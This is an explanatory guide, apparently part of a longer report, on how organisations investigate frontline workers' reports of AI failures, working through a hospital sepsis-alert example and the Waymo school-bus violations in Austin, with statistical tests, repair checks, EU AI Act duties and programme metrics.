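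The reviewer should judge a report's urgency from its description, because labels can mislead. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found only two reports labelled as deaths among those the FDA had received about AI devices. Both concerned a blood glucose monitor and described the death as unrelated to it. Labels that understate urgency are more dangerous. For example, a worker may tick "no harm" for a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught, although the same error might reach the next patient.

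Two reports are duplicates if they describe the same event, as when a nurse and a pharmacist both report one wrong dose. The reviewer should merge them but keep both accounts. Matching the patient, the time and the output works better than matching the wording. *TSGuard* (2025), a study of cloud services that run AI, sampled ten incidents for each type of root cause and found that users described a single cause in 4.8 to 7.6 different ways on average. Two reports with identical wording may also describe separate events, in which case both should count.

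### Grouping similar reports

*Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) describes Deblinder, an early tool for grouping failure descriptions. The researchers tried it on a model that detected, with over 99% accuracy, whether a person in a photograph was wearing glasses. They paid online workers to look at photographs the model had got wrong and suggest why, which produced 163 descriptions.

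Deblinder picks out key phrases from the descriptions and places phrases with similar meanings close together on a map, so "frames" appears near "rims". More common phrases appear larger. A developer reads the descriptions behind a phrase and collects those that might share a cause. To test a suspected cause, the developer can run the model on new photographs of the same kind, or edit a photograph, for example by darkening clear frames, to see whether the output changes.

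Both tests are necessary because the descriptions cover only failures. Many people may complain about clear frames even though the model is right about most people who wear them. The people who complain may also be wrong about the cause. Perhaps the people with clear frames were all wearing their glasses low on the face, and that caused the errors.

Ten AI practitioners tried Deblinder. Seven suspected that thin, clear or missing rims caused the model's failures, five suspected dark lenses and four suspected covered eyes. This overlap suggests that the map makes common complaints easy to find, but it is not evidence that the complaints identified the true causes. The online workers knew that the model had failed on every photograph they saw, so the study did not test whether people notice failures in ordinary use.

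A language model can now do a first sort of the reports, though it may need some help. In the AI scribe study, Dai and colleagues got a better-structured summary from GPT-4o when they first removed comments unrelated to safety than when they gave it all the comments.

Workers can also group the reports themselves. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) describes a system that estimates whether a Wikipedia edit is damaging. Volunteers on the Italian Wikipedia listed harmless edits that the system had flagged, and within hours they were sorting them under headings such as "corrections to the verb for have". The Italian word "ha" means "has", but the model had been counting it as laughter, a common sign of vandalism in English. An engineer who spoke no Italian might not have seen what those edits had in common. The developers say they might never have found the fault without the volunteers.

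### Replaying the case

Investigators should next run the logged input through the version of the system that the worker used, with the same settings. Updates are common, so the current version may give the right answer even if the old one was wrong. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates.

If a language model makes an error in 10% of runs, there is a 12% chance that 20 runs will all be correct (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Failing to reproduce an error is therefore weak evidence against the worker's report, especially if the log contains the faulty output.

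When the replay reproduces the error, investigators can change one input at a time. ORES lets its users do this. After complaints that it was biased against unregistered editors, Halfaker and Geiger's team rescored a set of edits as though unregistered editors had made them all. One type of model then flagged nearly every edit as damaging, while another still separated good edits from damaging ones. Only the editors' registration status had changed, so that change caused the first model's new flags.

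When the logs are missing or the supplier will not share them, *AI Morbidity and Mortality* recommends continuing the review with the clinical record, noting what is missing, and treating the gap as a fault to correct. Investigators may still be able to establish what went wrong for the patient, but they will have to leave the technical cause open.

### Looking for more instances

Investigators also need cases that nobody reported, including some in which the system worked. They can find such cases by searching the logs for places where the system's output conflicts with what people later did. *ORES-Inspect* (2024) does this with 35.6 million Wikipedia edits from 2019. It finds edits that the model classified as damaging but nobody reversed within a year, and edits that the model classified as not damaging but somebody reversed. Volunteers then label a selection to estimate how common each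 error is on a particular kind of page.

A hospital could look for sepsis alerts that led to no tests or treatment, and for patients who needed sepsis treatment but had no alert. This finds errors faster than reviewing a random sample, but it misses errors that everyone accepted.

### Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of use

Suppose nurses report 100 false sepsis alerts. Investigators replay ten and get the alert each time, which makes a display fault unlikely but does not explain the alerts. Forty-five of the reports came from night shifts, although only 20% of all alerts occur at night. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows what a deployer can infer from such a gap.

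If there were 10,000 alerts in all, 2,000 were at night and led to 45 reports, or 2.25 per 100 alerts, compared with 1 per 100 for the whole hospital. Night alerts therefore led to reports at 2.25 times the average rate. Dividing the night share of reports by the night share of alerts (45% / 20%) gives the same result.

Night shifts could have a high reporting rate because they have more failures or because their staff report more of them:

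reports per use = failures per use × reports per failure

This is true both of night shifts and of the hospital as a whole. Dividing the night figures by the hospital's gives:

2.25 = relative risk × relative readiness to report

The relative risk is the failure rate at night divided by the average failure rate. The relative readiness is the number of reports per failure at night divided by the average number of reports per failure. If the relative readiness is at most 1.5, the relative risk must be at least 2.25 / 1.5 = 1.5. In general, if a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of use, and its relative readiness is at most *b*, its relative risk is at least β/*b*.

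Because the average includes the night shifts, a night failure rate at least 1.5 times the average is at least 1.7 times the daytime rate.

The weak point is *b*, because it cannot be determined from the reports. *Beyond the report*, a study of incident reports in maternity care, concludes that the design of the reporting system, the organisation's culture and each worker's sense of personal risk affect what staff report. Night staff might report more because they have fewer colleagues to ask, or less because they are busy. Mistaken reports also count towards readiness, so a shift that often reports correct alerts as false will have a higher *b*.

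Here, *b* would have to be 2.25 to explain the whole gap. When Dai and colleagues simulated complaints about mortgage refusals, one group's relative readiness reached 2.7 in the scenario where applicants with the weakest finances complained most, so 2.25 is not implausibly high. A random sample of night and day alerts would measure the failure rates without any assumption about *b*. The reporting-share test takes much less work and can help a deployer decide whether to draw that sample.

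The share of use has to be measured in the same unit as the reports. For reports of false alerts, that means the share of alerts that occur at night, rather than the share of staff or patients. Groups can also be wards, software versions or part suppliers.

### Chance, repeated checks and one prolific reporter

The relative risk of 1.5 assumes that 45% is the true long-run share of reports from night shifts. With few reports, the true share could be far from 45%. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the true share, and the relative risk at the low end of each when *b* is 1.5.

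| Reports in all | From night shifts | Plausible range for the true share | Lowest plausible relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 23% to 68% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 45 | 35% to 55% | 1.17 |
| 400 | 180 | 40% to 50% | 1.33 |

With 20 reports, nights might be no worse than average. With 100, they are probably worse, but the deployer can no longer say that the relative risk is at least 1.5.

This assumes that the deployer looks at the data only once. A manager who checks after every report has many chances to catch a random run of night reports and raise a false alarm. Dai and colleagues therefore set a higher threshold for the number of reports from a group:

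*t* × β × share of use + ½ √(2.07 × *t* × ln(*k* × (2 + log₂ *t*)² / α))

Here *t* is the number of reports so far, *k* is the number of groups the deployer is checking, and α is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. To conclude that nights are worse than average when *b* is 1.5, β must be at least 1.5. With 100 reports, one group and α at 5%, the threshold is 30 + 19.4 = 49.4, so the deployer would need 50 night reports, but it has 45. For a single check planned in advance, 39 would have been enough. If the share of reports from nights stays at 45%, the deployer will have enough evidence by 200 reports, because 90 will be from nights and the threshold will be 87.9.

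Checking more groups requires only slightly more night reports. With ten groups instead of one, the deployer would need 53 out of 100 instead of 50. Looking for a larger difference can require far more reports. In one set of mortgage simulations, raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the average number needed from 519 to 9,977. Few hospitals will ever have that many reports, so it makes sense to start with a low β.

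The method can work quickly when the difference is large. Dai and colleagues applied it to US reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, divided into 29 groups by age and sex. With β at 2, one version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. But the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, whereas a hospital has to group its reports before it can run such a test.

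The calculations are also valid only if the reports are independent. Suppose one night nurse sent 25 of the 45 night reports, and nobody else sent more than five. If the deployer counts at most five from each person, 25 of the remaining 80 reports are from nights, or 31%. The ratio falls to 1.56 and the minimum relative risk to 1.04, before any allowance for chance, so little evidence remains that nights are worse.

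The nurse may still have found a real fault, and so may the physician who left 151 comments on the AI scribe. Investigators should replay those 25 cases regardless of the test result.

### Naming the conditions

The investigators compare the inputs for some night alerts with the laboratory's records. Overnight, the hospital sends many blood samples to a backup laboratory, which reports lactate in different units. Lactate often rises in sepsis. A normal result of about 1 in the hospital's usual units is about 9 in the backup laboratory's. The model receives the 9 without its units and treats it as dangerously high. When the investigators convert the results to the usual units and run the cases again, many of the alerts disappear.

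The same failure happens on weekend days, when the hospital also uses the backup laboratory. It does not happen at night when the main laboratory tests the sample. The failure therefore depends on which laboratory measured the lactate, not on the shift.

A deployer can reasonably call a failure mode confirmed when investigators can produce it by creating the conditions thought to cause it, remove it by changing those conditions, and find it in cases that nobody reported. If the possible harm is serious, the deployer may need to act while the failure mode is still only suspected.

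*AI Morbidity and Mortality* suggests recording each case as a chain of trigger, mechanism, clinical pathway and corrective action. In one of its examples, a doctor asks an AI system about refilling methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients normally take weekly. The trigger is that the records omit the frequency and the bottle is labelled "daily". The mechanism is that the AI accepts the label's instruction. The clinical pathway is a recommendation that could poison the patient if the doctor follows it, and the corrective actions include an automatic check of the drug's frequency.

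Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications in five such cases. But both had helped write the framework, and the cases were illustrations, so other reviewers may agree less often.

### Telling the causes apart

The same complaint, such as "the sepsis alert was wrong", can have at least six causes.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Example with a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The inputs were correct and staff used the system as intended, but the output was wrong | The model repeatedly flags patients recovering from surgery who have no infection |
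| Faulty data feed | The input differs from the original record, and correcting it corrects the output | A lactate result arrives in the wrong units |
| Poor fit with the workflow | The output was right but came too late, reached the wrong person or led to an unsuitable action | A correct alert triggers a standard order for fluids that a dialysis patient cannot clear |
| Misuse | Staff used the system for something outside its approved purpose | A ward uses low sepsis scores to decide who can go home |
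| Disputed policy | The system followed the organisation's rule, and workers object to the rule | Managers chose a low threshold to miss fewer cases, which causes more false alarms |
| Correct output that the worker disliked | Reviewers who examine the evidence independently support the output | The patient looked well to the nurse, but tests confirmed sepsis |

Investigators should check the data feed first, because they cannot attribute a failure to the model until they know it received the right information. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) analysed 385 faults in AI agents. The most common root causes were data that reached software in an unexpected form (28.0%) and changes in other software the agent depended on (21.9%). The proportions may differ for a hospital alert, but retraining a model would not fix either kind of fault.

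Investigators need as much evidence to blame misuse as to blame any other cause. *TSGuard* reports that cloud providers waste a lot of time investigating incidents that turn out to be users' mistakes, so a supplier has an understandable reason to suspect the user. The Post Office's treatment of its branch operators shows the harm that suspicion can do. Investigators should compare the approved use with what the worker was actually doing, then ask why the worker's actions made sense at the time. If many workers misuse a system in the same way, the system probably does not fit their work.

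A case can have more than one cause. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* examines where risk entered and how it spread, rather than choosing between blaming the AI and blaming the clinician. In the lactate example, the feed dropped the units, but the model also had no check for implausible jumps in a patient's results.

Outside coding systems are usually too coarse to identify a failure mode. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* used an international list of device problems with 27 main categories, one of which covers software, including AI. A deployer can add that category's code to its reports to compare them with other organisations' reports, but it should keep its own record of the cause.

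### When workers disagree or are wrong

Two nurses who disagree about whether an alert was false should write down their reasons before they discuss it. How to resolve the disagreement depends on what it is about. If it is about whether the patient was already taking antibiotics, they can check the patient's record. Whether the patient looked ill enough to need tests is a clinical judgement, so other clinicians should review it using only what the nurses could have known at the time. How many false alarms are acceptable is a policy decision, and replaying the case cannot settle it. The managers responsible should decide with the workers and publish their reasons.

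A majority vote is a poor way to settle any of these. Most workers may have accepted the same plausible error, and the one who disagrees may be the only person who works with the backup laboratory's results.

A worker can also be right that something failed but wrong about why, as the Deblinder paper warns. If the output was correct, the reviewer should explain the evidence to the worker and keep the report on file. Several mistaken reports about the same kind of output may mean that the on-screen explanation is poor.

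Sometimes workers are right and the test score is misleading. On the Basque Wikipedia, a volunteer noticed that a model for rating articles gave too much weight to category links. After Halfaker and Geiger's team removed the links from the model, its measured performance fell slightly, but editors said the ratings matched their understanding of quality better. Editors' opinions deserve a lot of weight in this case because editors decide what counts as a good article. A nurse's opinion of a sepsis alert still needs checking against tests and outcomes, because whether a patient has sepsis doesn't depend on the nurse's judgment.

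### Estimating reach and severity

Once investigators know the conditions, they can count every case that met them. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 sepsis alerts used a lactate result from the backup laboratory. Investigators rerun all 600 with the units corrected, and 240 disappear. Nurses had reported only 38 of these, so counting reports would have missed about five-sixths of the false alerts. Investigators should also ask when the hospital began using the laboratory and whether other systems receive the same results.

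Judging an error's severity requires tracing what happened after the AI produced it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin trace risk from the original fault through the AI's output, the workers' response and the resulting decision to any harm. Workers can stop an error at several of these points. Reviewers in the Kenyan clinics had found harmful AI recommendations in about 8% of visits, but a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, and the researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the AI. The rate of harmful recommendations was clearly different from the rate of harm to patients, but the trial doesn't show that the recommendations are safe, since a trial of that size could miss rare injuries.

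The investigators would check what treatment followed each of the 240 false sepsis alerts. They might find that 31 patients received fluids or antibiotics they did not need, and that one of them, a dialysis patient, developed fluid in the lungs. The severity rating should reflect the harm to that patient, even if the other 239 alerts did little or no lasting damage. It should also reflect the harm that a future false alert could plausibly cause.

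The investigators can then describe the failure mode in terms that an engineer can act on and a nurse can recognise: "When the backup laboratory measures lactate, the data feed drops the units, and the sepsis model treats normal results as dangerously high. This caused 240 false alerts in two months. Thirty-one patients received unnecessary treatment, and one suffered serious harm. We have not yet checked earlier months."

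## Repairing the fault and checking the repair in daily use

The hospital in the lactate example now knows why its sepsis model raises false alerts. But repairing the data feed may take weeks, and the backup laboratory will send more results tonight. The hospital has to limit the harm before it removes the cause, and these steps usually take different responses.

### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Who can usually order it | Main drawback |
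|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the system off | Serious harm is likely and nothing narrower would prevent it | The deployer, if it has the technical means; otherwise the supplier | Everyone loses the system's benefits |
| Roll back to an earlier version | The fault arrived with an update | The supplier, at the deployer's request | Faults that the update had repaired come back |
| Restrict use | The fault affects a known group, place or time | The deployer | Staff need another way to handle the excluded cases |
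| Change a threshold | The system gives too many or too few alerts in general | The deployer, if the supplier lets it adjust the setting | Fewer false alarms usually mean more missed cases |
| Repair the data feed | The system receives wrong inputs | Whoever runs the feed, often the deployer's IT department | Other systems may rely on the feed as it is |
| Retrain the model | The inputs are right and the outputs are wrong | The supplier | It is slow and can introduce new errors |
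| Warn users | The harm is minor, or a better response is not ready | The deployer | Busy people have to remember the warning |

One dialysis patient has already suffered serious harm, so a warning to nurses is not enough. If the model can run without lactate, the hospital could block the backup laboratory's lactate results and leave the alerts on. Raising the alert threshold would be a mistake, because a threshold high enough to prevent alerts caused by the inflated lactate results would also suppress alerts for patients who have sepsis.

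When the possible harm is serious, a deployer should restrict the system before anyone has found the cause. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, did this three times in 2026. On 20 April, one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo introduced new operating limits the same day, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It was still developing the permanent repair when NHTSA acknowledged the recall. Waymo also restricted freeway driving because of problems around construction zones. It began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June, according to its recall report to NHTSA. It paused freeway rides again in November after several cars entered a construction closure, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash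 far less than humans* (2026).

A deployer that depends on its supplier for a repair can still restrict or stop its own use of the system. The purchase contract should require the supplier to respond to serious faults within a set time, give notice of updates and let the deployer return to the previous version. If the supplier will not act, the deployer can report the fault to the regulator, and a hospital can also report it to ECRI, whose hazard reports reach other hospitals.

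People outside the supplier and the deployer have much less power. Waymo builds and runs its cars, so it is both. When its cars kept passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, the school district could ask Waymo to stop, send it citations and complain to regulators, but it could not order any of the responses in the table.

### How Austin found the violations

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus showing its red lights and stay stopped. In 2024 the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) put BusPatrol cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras film vehicles that pass while the bus's stop arm is out. BusPatrol's reviewers check the footage and district police confirm the violation, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally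 passing school buses*.

The district's bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars. Staff reviewed the footage only after a Waymo car passed a bus in Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The drivers' silence is understandable. Before the cameras arrived, the district had 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year, so one more would not have stood out, and afterwards the drivers knew the camera was recording.

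The Atlanta case also reached NHTSA through the media. The agency opened an inquiry on 17 October 2025 and judged in its *PE25013 Open Resume* that similar earlier incidents were likely, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

### The November update and the December recall

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of the fault. The company had designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way and drive it on while the stop arm was still out.

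Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and found the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a repair without waiting for the next regular release, and the cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

On 5 November, the day the rollout began, Waymo wrote to Austin ISD about the updates. The district replied on 20 November with *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). By then it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until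 it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

Those five violations are weak evidence that the repair failed. The latest of the 19 violations happened on 14 November, three days before the rollout ended, so the cars involved may not have had the new software yet. The district could not have known this if it believed the repair was already in place.

Four days after the district's letter, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those hours, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December. The company announced it three days later but declined to suspend service, saying it believed its recent fixes were enough (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). It also said the update had made its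 cars better than human drivers around school buses (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models due to possibly not stopping for school buses*, 2025).

The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. It therefore changed nothing in the cars, but it put Waymo's account of the cause and the repair on the public record, where others could check it.

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations had another cause or one that Waymo had not established. FOX 7 Austin reported that the violations began in the first week of classes in August, about a month before most cars had the faulty release. Cars could therefore have kept passing buses illegally even after a perfect repair of this fault.

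### Violations after the repair

On 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended, a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

Early that month Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, offered Waymo buses and a parking lot for testing. Waymo brought two cars, and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers and staff who spent four hours carrying out Waymo's requests. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News. On 19 December a Waymo car slowed but did not stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video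 shows*.

Waymo called the session a "collaborative data collection" on light patterns and conditions. It may have been useful for that, but four hours in a parking lot could not show that a rare fault was fixed. Suppose a car wrongly passes one stopped bus in 1,000, and the testers had 200 encounters. Even if the repair had done nothing, they would have an 82% chance of seeing no failures (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). To learn more from so few encounters, the testers would have to recreate the conditions that trigger the fault, such as an encounter in which the software classifies the car as blocking the bus.

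The violation of 12 January 2026 involved remote assistance, a part of the system that a test with only cars and buses would have left out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents separately from NHTSA, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

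This failure had a different cause from the one in the recall, where the software itself decided to move. An engineer could truthfully record that the repaired fault had not returned, but the district's reviewers again saw a Waymo car passing a bus while children were boarding. A deployer should therefore track both the cause it repaired and the outcome that people complained about.

By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, five of them since the rollout ended. That is about 0.6 a week, down from 1.5, which fits Waymo's statement that it had seen "material improvement". But those eight weeks included school holidays. If schools were open for five or six of them, the old rate would have produced about eight violations, with roughly a one in five chance of five or fewer. The NTSB is also investigating a pass on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event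 involving a Waymo vehicle*.

### The comparison with human drivers

The district argued that Waymo had not learned from its citations the way people do. It told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of drivers who receive one citation for passing a bus do not receive a second.

This comparison is unfair to Waymo because each citation goes to the vehicle's registered owner, and Waymo LLC owns the whole fleet (FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*). Suppose a company that has already been cited owns 100 cars, and each car has a 2% chance of being cited, the same chance that a driver cited once has of being cited again. The company then has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of receiving at least one more citation and looking like a repeat offender, even though its cars are no worse than those drivers.

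The 98% figure also doesn't prove that drivers learn. Few drivers pass a stopped bus in front of a camera in any given year, so most would avoid a second citation even if they had learned nothing from the first. The fall in illegal passes to a little over 7,000 since the cameras arrived is better evidence, and Hafezizadeh attributes it to a drop in repeat offenders.

A fairer test would compare Waymo's share of the citations with its share of encounters with stopped buses. The district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, so Waymo's 19 were about 0.3%. Its cars did better than average only if they made up more than that share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. The cameras film every car the same way, so the main possible bias is that reviewers looked harder for Waymo's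 cars after the Atlanta case.

Waymo has said only that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the regulator NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would allow an incident rate to be calculated, and how Waymo had first learned of each incident.

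A system can be safer than most drivers and still have a fault that its supplier said it had repaired, so neither Waymo's safety record nor the failings of human drivers answer the district's complaint. Human drivers do badly too. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, one of them right behind the Waymo car. Waymo also points out that its cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, and that no collision resulted from the recalled fault. These are good reasons not to ban the cars, but the district was right to expect more from Waymo than from a single driver, since one software change can correct every car in the fleet.

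### The 2026 recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the repair, and it will also investigate what caused them. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026" (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

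*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the filing, points out that a recall query is not a finding that the repair failed. The filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Without that total and the dates, "most" is hard to interpret, because the period after the repair was much longer than the period when the faulty release was in use. For example, if cars had passed 20 buses in the three months before the repair and 25 in the twelve months after it, 56% of the incidents would have come after the repair, even though the monthly rate fell by more than two-thirds.

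Waymo's claim about citations, if accurate, is strong evidence of improvement. Austin's schools were probably open for about 20 weeks between the end of March and early November, and at the old rate the cars would have received about 30 citations in that time. Luck cannot explain receiving none, although driving less at school hours could. But the violations between December and March show that the November update was not enough. Later software changes or better instructions for remote assistants may explain the improvement, and NHTSA's inquiry may establish which.

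### Checking a repair

A hospital that repairs its lactate feed can avoid several of the problems in Austin.

**The reported cases should become a permanent test.** The investigators have 600 alerts that used the backup laboratory's results. With the units corrected, 240 of them should disappear and the other 360 should still appear. The test should check both groups because a repair that ignored the backup laboratory altogether could remove some true alerts along with the false ones. The hospital should rerun the test whenever anyone changes the model or the feed.

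**The repair should be tested under local conditions.** The hospital should send a sample with a known lactate level to the backup laboratory at night and follow the result to the nurse's screen, because an engineer who types a result into the model with the right units skips the step that failed. It could also run the repaired version silently alongside the old one for a week and compare their alerts. The trial should include the people a system depends on, such as Waymo's remote assistants.

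**The deployer should ask the people who found the fault to watch for its return, because they know what it looks like.** The night nurses should have a quick way to report another suspicious alert, and the hospital should decide in advance how long they need to watch. A useful minimum is the time in which the old fault would have produced three reports on average. If the repair changed nothing and reports arrive independently, the chance of receiving none in that time is about 5%. Nurses reported 38 false alerts in two months, so they would need to watch for about five days, or a little longer to include a weekend. In Austin, at 1.5 violations a week, the minimum was two school weeks. If workers report a fault only once a quarter, the minimum is nine months, and the deployer will have to rely more on the permanent test.

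Waymo sent its letter on 5 November, 12 days before the last car had the update, and the violations in between damaged the district's trust in the repair. A hospital should tell staff when every ward will have the new version, what problems they may still see before then and which related problems will remain afterwards. If the fault comes back, the hospital should reopen the original case to keep the earlier reports and the failed repair on the same record.

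Any restriction should stay in place until the repair passes these checks. Whoever imposes it should write down at the time what evidence would justify lifting it. Otherwise it may be lifted because of pressure to resume normal service.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act will make some of this compulsory for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many used in hiring, credit, education and emergency triage. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions and give the supplier relevant information for its own monitoring. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which helps investigators replay a case.

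If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the national authority without undue delay. A hospital with good evidence that a high-risk system is harming patients would therefore have to suspend it rather than wait for the next update.

The Act has separate rules for serious incidents, meaning incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. The deployer must immediately tell the supplier, then the importer or distributor and the authority.

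Under Article 73, the supplier must report to the authority as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did. It must normally do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. For AI that is itself a medical device, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law already requires reports of other serious incidents.

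A near miss such as Adam Hart's would not count as a serious incident, since the patient came to no harm. The Act also does not require deployers to tell workers what happened after they reported a problem. A deployer that collects only what the law requires will therefore miss many of the warnings a frontline programme is meant to find.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

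### Measuring the whole programme

A programme needs better measures than the number of reports. Five show more directly whether reports lead to repairs.

Two of them are the **time from the first report to confirmation** of a failure mode and the **time from the first report to repair**. Both depend heavily on which dates the deployer uses. Waymo's repair took 56 days from the first case its monitoring detected to the end of the rollout. It took about 90 days counting from the first week of school, when the district's cameras were already recording violations, and at least seven months if the repair was complete only when the violations stopped. A deployer should count from the earliest report, even if nobody understood it at the time, until the repair has passed its checks in daily use.

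The median repair time should also include failure modes that are still open. Suppose a hospital has confirmed ten failure modes and repaired six, in 5, 10, 15, 25, 30 and 40 days. The median for those six is 20 days. If the other four have been open for more than 100 days, the median for all ten will be 35 days, however long those four take to repair.

The **share of reporters answered** should count only people who learned what the deployer decided and why. Counting automatic receipts would push the figure to 100%, because they are easy to send to everyone. The deployer can leave out anonymous reporters it cannot reach, but should say how many there were.

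**Recurrence** is the share of repaired failure modes that come back within a fixed period, such as six months. The deployer should count returns of the same cause separately from returns of the same outcome. On 12 January, Waymo had the same outcome return from a different cause, so counting only causes would have made the repair look successful.

Finally, the deployer can calculate the **share of confirmed failures first found by workers** rather than by engineers, the supplier or patients. Several groups may claim credit for the same failure, so the deployer should use dated records to decide who found it first. Even dated records can leave the answer unclear. Waymo's monitoring found the first known case of the recalled fault, but the district's cameras had already filmed Waymo cars passing buses, and the drivers of those buses had reported nothing.

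The deployer should not set a target for this share, since it may fall either because automatic monitoring has improved or because workers have stopped reporting. The deployer can tell which by checking whether structured reviews are finding errors that workers saw and did not report. If the share stays near zero for a year and those reviews find little that the engineers had missed, the programme may not be worth continuing for that system.
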